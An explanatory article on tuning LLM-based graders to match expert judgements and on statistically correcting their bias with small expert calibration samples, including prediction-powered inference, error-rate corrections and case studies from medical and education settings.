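An expert's grade can show that an automated grader was wrong, and a comment can also explain why. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a tool that stores both. Suppose a customer complains about being charged twice, and a chatbot correctly explains that one charge will be reversed. The grader might approve the reply, while an expert in customer support finds it cold and says it should start with reassurance. The tool uses a model to turn such comments into general guidelines, and it also stores the individual cases. For each new answer, the grader's prompt includes all the guidelines and the most similar stored cases.

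Databricks found visible improvement after two to ten examples. With five or fewer, comments were slightly more useful than bare grades, but the difference shrank with more examples. Tuning on up to 50 examples cost about 3 cents and took 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for automatic prompt revision. But the cost and time figures come from datasets built for an earlier grader, Prometheus, and GPT-4 supplied the grades in those datasets.

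Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used real expert grades to tune a grader in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*. Experts scored 50 AI-written data analysis notebooks from 1 to 3 on up to nine qualities and briefly justified each score. The grader's average error fell from 0.68 to 0.18 points on how the notebook trained its model, from 0.56 to 0.13 on how it used the model, and from 0.47 to 0.05 on how it filled in missing data. The last result would be consistent with a sample of only 19 notebooks and a fall in total error from nine points to one.

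The other six qualities showed no significant change. Four had started with an error of 0.10 or less, so there was little to correct. On data exploration, where the experts disagreed most, the error rose slightly, though this could be chance. The grader needed the stored cases as well as the guidelines. With the guidelines alone, the error on logging experiments rose from 0.06 to 0.40, perhaps because a rule that was right for one notebook was too broad for others. Databricks makes the tool, and the study did not compare it with simply putting a few graded notebooks in the prompt.

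### Soft prompt tuning

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning adds vectors in front of the text and adjusts them until the model's grades match the human grades. The added vectors do not have to correspond to words, and the model itself stays fixed.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 32 such vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, this means training about 131,000 numbers and leaving the model's eight billion parameters alone. For a one-digit score, the training loss is essentially:

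L = −log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the grader gives to the human score y. If the human score is 4 and the grader gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising that probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so putting the remaining probability on 5 gives the same loss as putting it on 1.

The training set had 9,615 chatbot replies and the test set had 1,941. Three annotators had scored each reply for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the rounded average of their scores was the target. With a short rubric, soft prompts improved all four models' agreement with the annotators on all three qualities. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did.

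Some of the gains from tuning are less impressive than they look, because the untuned models misused the scale. Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, on which 5 means harmless. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B the annotators' longer guidelines raised its alpha on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training. The GPT models received only the short rubric, so the longer guidelines might have raised their alpha too.

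Nobody can read a soft prompt to see what standard it contains, and a builder who changes the model generally has to train a new one. Moving to another dataset also reduces accuracy. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements rated for toxicity, the best tuned grader reached an alpha of 0.62, though this was still far better than the untuned models, three of which scored below zero.

### Fine-tuned graders

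Fine-tuning changes the model's own parameters. LoRA, a common version that uses fewer computing resources, trains a small set of parameters added to the model. Prometheus, an early open grader from 2023, is a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100,000 answers that GPT-4 had graded with written rubrics, so it mostly learned to reproduce GPT-4's grading. Its developers reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4 when it had a rubric and a reference answer. Prometheus 2 added pairwise comparison in 2024.

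To train a grader on pairwise choices, developers usually have the model give each answer a score, s, and minimise this loss:

L = −log σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A is the answer the expert preferred, and B is the other. The function σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability that A is better. If the grader scores A at 2 and B at 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the other way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the adjustment is larger when the grader ranked them in the wrong order.

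The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. A grader trained this way can rank answers, but its scores have no natural pass mark. The loss can also reflect disagreement among the experts. If three of five prefer answer A to answer B, the builder can give the loss for ranking A higher a weight of 0.6 and the loss for ranking B higher a weight of 0.4. The combined loss is then lowest when the grader gives A a 60% chance of being better.

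The usual danger is that a fine-tuned grader learns a shortcut. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined graders that look for the faulty step in a record of an AI agent's work. In 311 records from one system, the benchmark's creators had inserted an error at a known step, so no expert had to find it. Fine-tuned graders found the error in at least 99.7% of the records, 41 percentage points more than GPT-4.1. But inserting the error had also removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps, which revealed where the error was.

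When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned graders lost between 31 and 99 points, while untuned graders lost at most 9. A grader tuned on experts could learn a similar shortcut, for instance if most of the bad answers in its training set came from one chatbot with a recognisable style.

### Learning to reason before the verdict

Fine-tuning on finished explanations teaches a model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own reasoning and rewards it when the verdict is right. Typically, the model grades the same answer several times, and the training compares each attempt with the others:

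advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If six of eight attempts reach the right verdict and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.75. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the grader learns nothing from that answer.

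Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write out a discussion between several imaginary graders before giving its verdict. They had strong models discuss 20,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the site visitor's vote, and trained the small model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, useful discussion and the right format. The model chose the better answer in 74.5% of pairs on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 65.8% for the best specialised 70-billion-parameter grader.

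The filtering is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to match experts. It keeps the cases where the strong models already agreed with people and discards the cases where they disagreed, which a tuned grader most needs to learn. The researchers also adapted the grader to each new benchmark with 200 to 500 labelled pairs, which raised the JudgeBench result to 77.9%. But a model had written the wrong answer in some of these pairs, and the same filter applied, so the improvement is not evidence that a few hundred expert grades would have the same effect.

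In other studies, the "expert" is a model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), for example, a language model with a simple, open-ended prompt gave the "expert" feedback on alignment research plans. Such results may show that a training method works, but they do not measure agreement with human specialists.

### Some experts are much harder to match

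Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tuned a separate grader for each of nine experts in language technology and the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from only a small number of each expert's grades. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the expert's score on other proposals.

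| Expert | No tuning | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 42% | 34% |
| C | 2% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 9% | 30% | 46% |
| E | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all nine | 16% | 27% | 33% |

The untuned grader was already fairly close to expert A, and fine-tuning hardly changed that. It started much further from expert D but ended up matching D best of all nine experts, so a poor match before tuning does not show that an expert is impossible to imitate. The grader did not match expert E well with any method.

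Lin and colleagues also tried editing the model's parameters directly, which raised exact matches from 18% to 45% on technical validity but only from 1% to 7% on innovativeness. A grader can judge much of a proposal's technical merit from the text, but to judge whether an idea is new, it also has to know what else exists.

Adding the experts' own descriptions of their criteria to these edits lowered the match for seven of the nine and raised it for only one. Timing may explain why stored comments helped but these descriptions mostly did not. The notebook experts justified each score as they gave it, while these experts described their criteria in a questionnaire after scoring and may have rationalised. A builder should therefore ask for reasons during grading.

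The experts were also inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny. If the figure is typical, though, exact agreement is too strict a target, because even a grader that matched an expert's first scores perfectly would usually differ from the second scores by a point.

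### Copying one expert's severity

Tuning on one expert also teaches the grader how strict that expert is, and it can learn this before it learns anything about quality. Suppose an expert passes 70% of answers and the grader can't yet tell good answers from bad. The loss is lowest when the grader gives every answer a 70% chance of passing.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) shows how much the choice of expert could matter. Two clinicians judged whether 50 AI replies handled missing information appropriately. One approved 52% of the replies and the other 70%, and they agreed on 74%. These figures imply the following counts:

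| | Lenient clinician approves | Lenient clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict clinician approves | 24 | 2 |
| Strict clinician rejects | 11 | 13 |

A grader that copied the strict clinician perfectly would approve 26 replies, and one that copied the lenient clinician would approve 35. If a hospital required at least 60% of replies to be appropriate, the system would fail with the first grader and pass with the second. Each grader would score 100% on new replies graded by its own clinician, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

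In the AstraZeneca study, the five experts used the same written descriptions, but each marked between 1 and 13 of 30 answers as falling short of the assistant's intended scope. The HealthBench physicians differed little in overall severity. Before tuning, a builder can compare the experts' average grades on a shared set of answers. If the averages differ, the tuning set should include grades from all the experts in similar proportions.

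Pairwise training removes a constant difference in severity, because it depends only on which answer the expert prefers. The grader still learns an expert's preferences, such as a dislike of long answers. Comparing the tuned grader with an expert whose grades were left out of the tuning can reveal either problem.

### Keeping tuning and test grades apart

A builder needs three separate sets of graded answers. The first provides examples and training data, the second is used to choose between prompts or settings, and the third is used for a single final test. A reasonable split of 200 graded answers might be 40, 60 and 100.

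The second set cannot also serve as the final test because choosing the best of many attempts favours lucky ones. If 20 prompts all have a true agreement of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best would be expected to score about 87% on 100 answers. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the chosen prompt still looks better than it is. Janusko and colleagues used test-set results to choose between two ways of starting the training, which slightly inflates their best figures.

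The builder should also keep all answers to the same question together, in either the tuning set or the test set. The business questions in the Ragas guide, for example, each have several answers, some of which passed and some of which failed. If a question has answers in both sets, the grader may do well on the test because it has learned what that question requires. If the grader will have to judge new chatbots, answers from some chatbots should appear only in the final test.

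When grades are scarce, cross-validation uses them more efficiently. Nosov and colleagues divided their 50 notebooks into four groups, tuned the grader on three and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. Each test therefore excluded the notebooks used to tune that grader. The combined results estimate how well the tuning procedure works, and the final grader, tuned on all 50 notebooks, should do about as well.

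None of this protects against a shortcut that appears throughout the dataset. Xu and Gao used separate tasks for training and testing, but the fine-tuned graders still scored almost 100% because the shortcut was present in both. At least part of the final test should therefore come from a different source, such as answers collected later or from another hospital.

### Tuning or a stronger model

A stronger model needs no training data and can be replaced as soon as a better one appears. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 answers, used them to tune a grading prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then tried the finished prompt on other models. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the labels, both on the 540 answers and on 108 held-out answers, although nobody had tuned the prompt for it.

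Specialised training does not guarantee an advantage either. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, a general 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek ranked higher on average than all eight existing specialised graders. *SLMJury* (2026) found that Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no special training in grading, agreed with the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks.

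But even a stronger model cannot apply a standard it hasn't been given. Goldfarb and colleagues had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build graders for news sources from a minimal description of the task. These graders agreed with the experts on which sources were problematic with kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the grader built on the experts' standards. The agents had neither those standards nor any expert labels, so the comparison shows the value of the experts' input. It doesn't show that tuning was necessary, because a strong model with the same standards in its prompt might have needed none.

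Cost is the other argument for tuning. The researchers who found Claude Opus 5 most accurate used Kimi K3 for their full dataset because they considered Opus too expensive. On one dataset, Databricks found that GPT-4.1-mini matched GPT-5.2 after 50 examples. A small tuned grader can also run on a hospital's own computers, which may matter more than its price if patient records must stay on site.

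The sensible first step is to test a strong model with the full rubric and guidelines, then add a few graded examples with reasons. If the model still makes the same kinds of mistakes, prompt revision or stored comments can address them with 50 to a few hundred expert grades. Fine-tuning makes sense mainly for a grader that will run very often or has to run locally, and only with enough expert grades to test it properly. With any method, the graded answers and the experts' reasons are worth keeping, because the builder can reuse them to tune and test the next model.

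## Correcting the grader's scores with a small expert sample

Even a well-tuned grader makes mistakes, and grading more answers doesn't average them out if most go in the same direction. A builder who needs only an overall figure, such as a chatbot's pass rate, can measure and correct for this bias with a calibration sample, a small set of answers that both experts and the grader have graded. The corrected figure can be trustworthy even though many individual grades are still wrong. Like a final test set, the calibration sample has to be separate from the tuning set.

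### Working back from the error rates

Suppose a grader passes 90% of the answers that experts consider good and 30% of those they consider bad. If half of a chatbot's answers are good, the grader correctly passes 45% of all answers (0.9 × 0.5) and wrongly passes another 15% (0.3 × 0.5). Its pass rate is therefore 60%, even though only 50% of the answers are good.

In general, the grader's pass rate is:

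P = sT + f(1 − T)

T is the true pass rate, s is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f is the share of bad answers that it passes. Solving for T gives the correction:

T = (P − f) / (s − f)

In the example, T = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, and its main example uses the same error rates as the one here.

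The bias depends on how good the chatbot is:

| True pass rate | Grader's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

This grader scores poor chatbots too high and very good ones too low, which shrinks the differences between them. An improvement of ten percentage points shows up as six.

The builder has to estimate s and f from the calibration sample, and dividing by s − f magnifies any error in the estimates, so the margin of error must allow for this. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 model grades and 200 expert grades at 21 true pass rates. The usual 95% interval around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the bias was small. Their interval for the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

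### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that does not need the two error rates. It treats the grader's grades as predictions of the experts' grades and corrects their average:

estimate = grader's average on the large set + average of (expert's grade − grader's grade) on the calibration sample

Suppose the same grader has marked 10,000 answers and passed 60% of them. The builder draws another 200 answers at random from the same chatbot, and both the experts and the grader mark them:

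| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 95 | 11 |
| Experts fail | 29 | 65 |

The experts pass 106 answers in the sample (53%) and the grader passes 124 (62%), so the grader's pass rate is 9 points higher. The grader passes 60% of the large set, which makes the corrected pass rate 60 − 9 = 51%. This is lower than the experts' 53% because the grader passes a smaller share of the large set than of the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers.

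The standard error has one part for each set:

SE = √(V_G / N + V_D / n)

V_G is the variance of the grader's grades on the N answers in the large set, and V_D is the variance of the differences on the n answers in the calibration sample. Here SE = √(0.24 / 10,000 + 0.192 / 200) = 0.031, so the 95% margin of error is about 6.1 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 expert grades, so even a million more model grades would reduce the margin by less than 0.1 points.

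A weak grader can add more noise than it removes, so later versions of the method give its grades a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on the large set − grader's average on the calibration sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert grades. The best weight is the covariance of the experts' and the grader's grades, divided by the variance of the grader's grades and by 1 + n/N. In the example it is 0.61, which gives an estimate of 51.8%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that with a suitable weight the interval can always be at least as narrow as one from the expert grades alone. This guarantee applies to large samples.

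The table compares the methods on these data, where the true rate is 50%. The last column shows how many expert grades would give the same precision without a grader.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Equivalent expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 60.0% | ±1.0 | – |
| Experts alone | 53.0% | ±6.9 | 200 |
| Error rates | 49.6% | ±9.5 | 105 |
| Average difference | 51.0% | ±6.1 | 253 |
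| Weighted difference | 51.8% | ±5.5 | 312 |

The grader alone has by far the smallest margin, but it is the only method whose interval excludes the true rate. The error-rate correction's estimate happens to be closest to 50%, but its margin is wider than if the builder had ignored the grader.

This is a general weakness of the error-rate correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the correction is always less precise than adding the average difference. The paper also shows that, for pass-or-fail grades, the weighted version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues calculate when the error-rate correction beats using human grades alone. If half the answers are good and the grader is equally accurate on good and bad ones, the grader has to be right more than 85%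 of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### How many expert grades this saves

The grader in the example agrees with the experts on 160 of 200 answers, or 80%. With its help, about 128 expert grades would give the same margin of error as 200 without it, saving 72 grades, or 36%. If a clinician's grade costs nearly $8 and a model grade 5 cents, as for the clinical summaries earlier, this would save about $560 on expert grades, but the 10,000 model grades would cost $500. Running the grader on only 2,000 answers would cost $100 and save 69 expert grades.

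When there are many model grades, the share of expert grades saved is approximately r², the squared correlation between the experts' grades and the grader's. In the example, r is 0.60 and r² is 0.37. The next table shows how the saving depends on agreement and the true pass rate, for a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers.

| Agreement with experts | Saving if 50% of answers are good | Saving if 90% are good |
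|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 6% |
| 80% | 36% | 17% |
| 90% | 64% | 39% |
| 95% | 81% | 61% |

In practice, agreement is often near the top of this table. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences in about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If people had preferred each side equally often and GPT-5.2's errors were symmetrical, using it would reduce the number of human votes needed by only about 13%. The paper tries to increase this saving by training a classifier to find the comparisons on which the grader is likely to agree with people.

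Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a grader agrees with the experts no more often than the system under test gives a good answer, r² is at most 0.5. The grader can then at best halve the number of expert grades needed for a given precision, however many model grades the builder collects. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail grades and random samples, no other unbiased method can do better.

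For example, if a very good system gets 95% of answers right, experts will fail only 5% of its answers. A grader that is wrong on 5% of answers then makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find, so its grades carry limited information about which answers are bad.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain on real data. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, this maximum came close to two for some systems but never reached it. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when the best models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far lower. Although those models are now old, the limit depends on how accurate the grader is relative to the system, so it also applies to a 2026 grader judging a stronger new model.

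The limit of two does not apply when grading is easier than answering. A grader with a good rubric or a reference solution may make far fewer mistakes than the system under test, which had neither. If it makes half as many, the limit rises to four. A grader can also report how likely an answer is to be good, instead of just passing or failing it. On MMLU this consistently increased the saving, but the saving stayed below two when the grader was weaker than the system under test.

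A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a grader will save many expert grades or produce a correct ranking. Suppose experts pass 90% of a chatbot's answers, and a grader passes 90% of them at random. The two agree 82% of the time, and the grader's average is exactly right. But its grades are uncorrelated with the experts', so it saves no expert grades. Dorner and colleagues show that such cases exist at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

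They also show how an accurate grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the grader would, plus some that the grader would get wrong. If the grader uses its own answers as the key, it marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model ranks last.

### Comparing two systems

A builder often wants to know which of two chatbots is better, and by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this question. For each input that both systems handled, the method subtracts one system's grade from the other's, once using the human grades and once using the automatic ones. It then corrects the average automatic difference in the same way as a pass rate.

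The saving is now the squared correlation between the two sets of differences, which may be much lower than the correlation between the grades themselves. For example, experts and the grader may both give low grades to answers on a hard question. This raises the correlation between their grades, but the effect cancels out when one chatbot's grade is subtracted from the other's. Gao and colleagues propose choosing a grader by its average saving over all pairs of systems. On six datasets of machine translations, comparing two systems generally required fewer human grades when both were graded on the same source texts than on different ones.

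Builders who skip the correction risk finding differences that do not exist. If a grader slightly favours one chatbot's style, a test on thousands of its grades can make that preference look like a highly significant difference in quality. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that this risk was greatest when agreement with people was "almost perfect", for many measures of agreement on numerical grades. One likely reason is that a very consistent grader has little random noise to hide a small bias.

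As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a grader worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if r² is below 0.2. The grader in the example, at 0.37, would fall just short of the 0.4 threshold. The accompanying software, evalstats, automatically applies a suitable correction but gives no results with fewer than 15 expert grades. That is the minimum for the calculation to work, and checking how closely a grader matches the experts takes far more.

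### Modelling why the grader differs

Prediction-powered inference corrects a total without explaining what the grader gets wrong. Bridge, a method from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tries to explain the differences and correct individual grades. It assumes that people's grades depend on an underlying quality score, Z_H, and that the grader's depend on a distorted version of the same score:

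Z_G = βZ_H + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the answer, such as its length. The γ for each feature measures how much it raises or lowers the grader's score relative to people's scores, and β stretches or compresses the scale.

Neither score can be observed directly, so Bridge calculates Z_G from how likely the grader is to give each possible grade. The builder can read these probabilities from the model's output or estimate them by running the grader many times. For pass-or-fail grades, Z_G is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a pass, so a probability of 80% becomes a score of 1.39. The builder then fits a regression that predicts the human grades from Z_G and the features, which gives β and the γ values. To correct a new grade, the builder subtracts the effect of the features from Z_G and divides by β.

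Maia Polo and colleagues tested six graders, including GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned Prometheus 2, on BiGGen Bench, where people had scored answers on five levels using detailed rubrics, and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They fitted Bridge without any features to between 20 and 320 human grades. Averaged over the six graders, the corrected grades matched people's more often than the raw ones did, and their probabilities were more realistic. Adding features sometimes helped further, but most of the improvement came without them.

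The features were more useful for diagnosis. All six graders gave longer answers lower scores than people did, on both datasets, although critics often say that model graders favour long answers. On Chatbot Arena, γ per standard deviation of length ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. If people considered two answers equally good and one was a standard deviation longer, GPT-4.1 would pick the longer one 37% of the time, ignoring ties and assuming it otherwise judged as people do. The graders also gave less credit than people for creativity and more for bold text.

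A builder who assumed that graders favour long answers, and marked those answers down, would have moved these graders' scores further from people's. But these people were mostly website visitors, and a panel of physicians may well like long answers less. Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences on technical questions, though they had less data there.

Bridge can mislead if the real relationship is not a straight line or an important feature is missing. It also shows only associations, so the length effect may partly reflect something else about long answers. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it doesn't guarantee an unbiased average. A builder can combine the two by correcting individual grades with Bridge and then using a fresh calibration sample to correct their average. The corrected average is unbiased whether or not Bridge made the grades more accurate, but the margin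 of error will be smaller if it did.

### The MeditronFO grader

A grader can match experts well in a validation study and still give a very different total from another grader. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) developed a set of open medical models and tested them on HealthBench, using Gemma 4 31B as the grader instead of the original, GPT-4.1. To validate the new grader, they compared Gemma's judgements with physicians' on the same 29,511 cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. On an F1 measure, Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another's.

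They then compared Gemma's scores for one model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's published scores, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader. HealthBench has a full set of conversations, a hard subset, and a "consensus" subset that uses only 34 general criteria.

| Part of HealthBench | GPT-4.1's score | Gemma's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.0 | 59.9 | +6.9 |
| Hard | 22.8 | 34.4 | +11.6 |
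| Consensus | 90.6 | 84.2 | −6.4 |

No single constant removes these differences. Subtracting 6.9 points from Gemma's scores would correct the full set, but leave the score 4.7 points too high on the hard subset and make it 13.3 points too low on the consensus subset. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation and stricter on the 34 general criteria.

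The validation could not have revealed this, because the physicians' labels cover only the 34 general criteria. Such a partial check can be misleading. For example, the consensus score from an older grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was within half a point of GPT-4.1's, but its score on the hard subset was 27.4 points higher.

The two graders marked different answers, since OpenAI and the MeditronFO team each ran gpt-oss-120b themselves. The difference in answers probably explains little of the gap, because the scores Gemma gave the model at low reasoning effort were higher than those OpenAI had published for high effort, on both the full and hard sets. It is also unclear which grader is closer to physicians, because GPT-4.1 is also a model. The MeditronFO team therefore compares models only under the same grader and does not compare its scores with published ones.

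To correct Gemma's total, the team would also need physicians' grades on the conversation-specific criteria. It could then estimate the average difference between Gemma's grades and the physicians' for each type of criterion, and weight each difference by how much that type contributes to the score. Stratified prediction-powered inference works this way.

### When corrections fail

A calibration sample can go out of date when the work being graded changes. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot in the first example until 80% of its answers are good. If the grader's error rates stay the same, it passes 78% of them (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The old calibration sample had an average difference of about −10 points, so prediction-powered inference using it would give 68%, which is 12 points too low. The error-rate correction gives the correct 80%, from (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60. Lee and colleagues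 prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, despite its wider margins.

The correction only works if the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose answer key gives the true results. Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate by the answer key.

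| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates, shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error rates, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted difference, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse. The grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (s − f = 0.38) than for Gemma (s − f = 0.09). When s − f is small, a slight mistake in the error rates causes a large error in the corrected pass rate. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and the builder's estimate of how often the grader passes bad answers is five percentage points too low. If the grader actually passes 90% of good answers and 35% of bad ones, the corrected pass rate is about 4 points too high. If it passes 60% of good answers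 and 55% of bad ones, the corrected rate is 25 points too high.

The weighted difference at least favoured the right model, but it also overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for every system and treating a low value, or a large difference between systems, as a reason to weaken the claim. The correction can still mislead when these checks look acceptable, as they did on maths questions, where the two models were almost level but the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind. It is safest to have experts grade a new random sample from each system, and to repeat this whenever the system, the type of question or the grader changes.

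A biased sample causes similar errors. Suppose the builder asks experts to check only the answers that the grader passed, perhaps because patients will see only those. In the first example, 75% of these are good, so the average difference is −25 points and the corrected pass rate is 35% instead of 50%. If half the sample comes from the passes and half from the fails, the result is closer, but it is still about 54% unless the builder weights the two groups, as with any stratified sample. Samples of user complaints are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how likely each answer was to prompt a complaint.

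Finally, these methods treat the experts' grades as the truth. The two clinicians who judged the same 50 replies passed 52% and 70% of them, so a calibration sample from the stricter clinician would pull any grader's average towards 52%, and a sample from the more lenient one would pull it towards 70%. Calibrating on the *SummEval* crowd's grades would have pulled the grader towards scores that could not distinguish one system from another.

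The correction can introduce errors when the grader is right and the experts are wrong. If pharmacists overlook a dangerous drug interaction and the grader fails the answer for that interaction, the correction counts the fail as the grader's mistake and raises the pass rate. To find such cases, the builder can ask other experts to review some of the answers on which the grader and the panel disagreed, and show them the grader's reasons.

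## Using the grader's scores

A corrected average is enough to compare two chatbots, but many uses of a grader depend on its individual verdicts. How closely those verdicts must match the experts' depends on what they are used for. A false alarm in a monitoring system wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. The same mistake in a professional exam could keep a candidate out of a career, and in training it could teach a model a bad habit.

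### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a company uses a grader to look for dangerous answers from a chatbot that gives one in every 10,000. The grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of the safe answers. In a million answers, it flags the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 safe ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. The share of flags that are right is called precision:

precision = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

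Here p is the share of answers that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous answers that the grader flags, and f is the share of safe answers that it flags. This grader agrees with experts on 99% of answers, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99.99%. f would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% for half the flags to be right.

False alarms are fairly cheap to count because experts only have to read the flagged answers. Missed failures are much harder to count because experts would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen answers to find a single dangerous one. At the clinicians' rate of nearly $8 per answer, that would cost nearly $80,000.

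The automated graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, raised so many false alarms that analysts could not find the real failures. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe how the company changed 21 graders, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Most of the graders now run three to five times on the same response and flag it only if it fails every time. The team also chose a model for each grader separately and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear failures count. The rubric for excessive praise used to fail any response with three praising phrases close together, even if it also gave the pupil specific corrections, but three phrases are no longer enough on their own.

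The team tested the old and new graders on 2,482 invented cases, then checked which flags were right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught by the worst grader | 73% | 100% |

Precision on real conversations could be quite different. The 21 graders gave about 52,000 verdicts on the invented cases, and 45 of these were false alarms, a rate of 0.09%. If real failures occurred in only one verdict in 10,000, the same false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 10%, even if the graders caught every failure. Real conversations may cause fewer false alarms, since the team chose difficult scenarios. But the team also tuned the graders on these cases, which probably makes the graders look more accurate than they are.

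The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 570 invented severe failures, 12 to 79 per grader. A grader that catches all 12 of its cases could still plausibly miss a quarter of such failures. The cases were deliberately obvious, so the results are weak evidence about milder ones. Requiring several runs to agree before failing an answer makes missed failures more likely. If a grader fails 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and its runs are independent, requiring three unanimous runs would cut false alarms to 0.1% of good answers but catch only 73% of bad ones. Both effects are smaller in practice because runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because the graders only inform decisions about the product, and separate safeguards work in real time. They would not use the same rule for front-line moderation.

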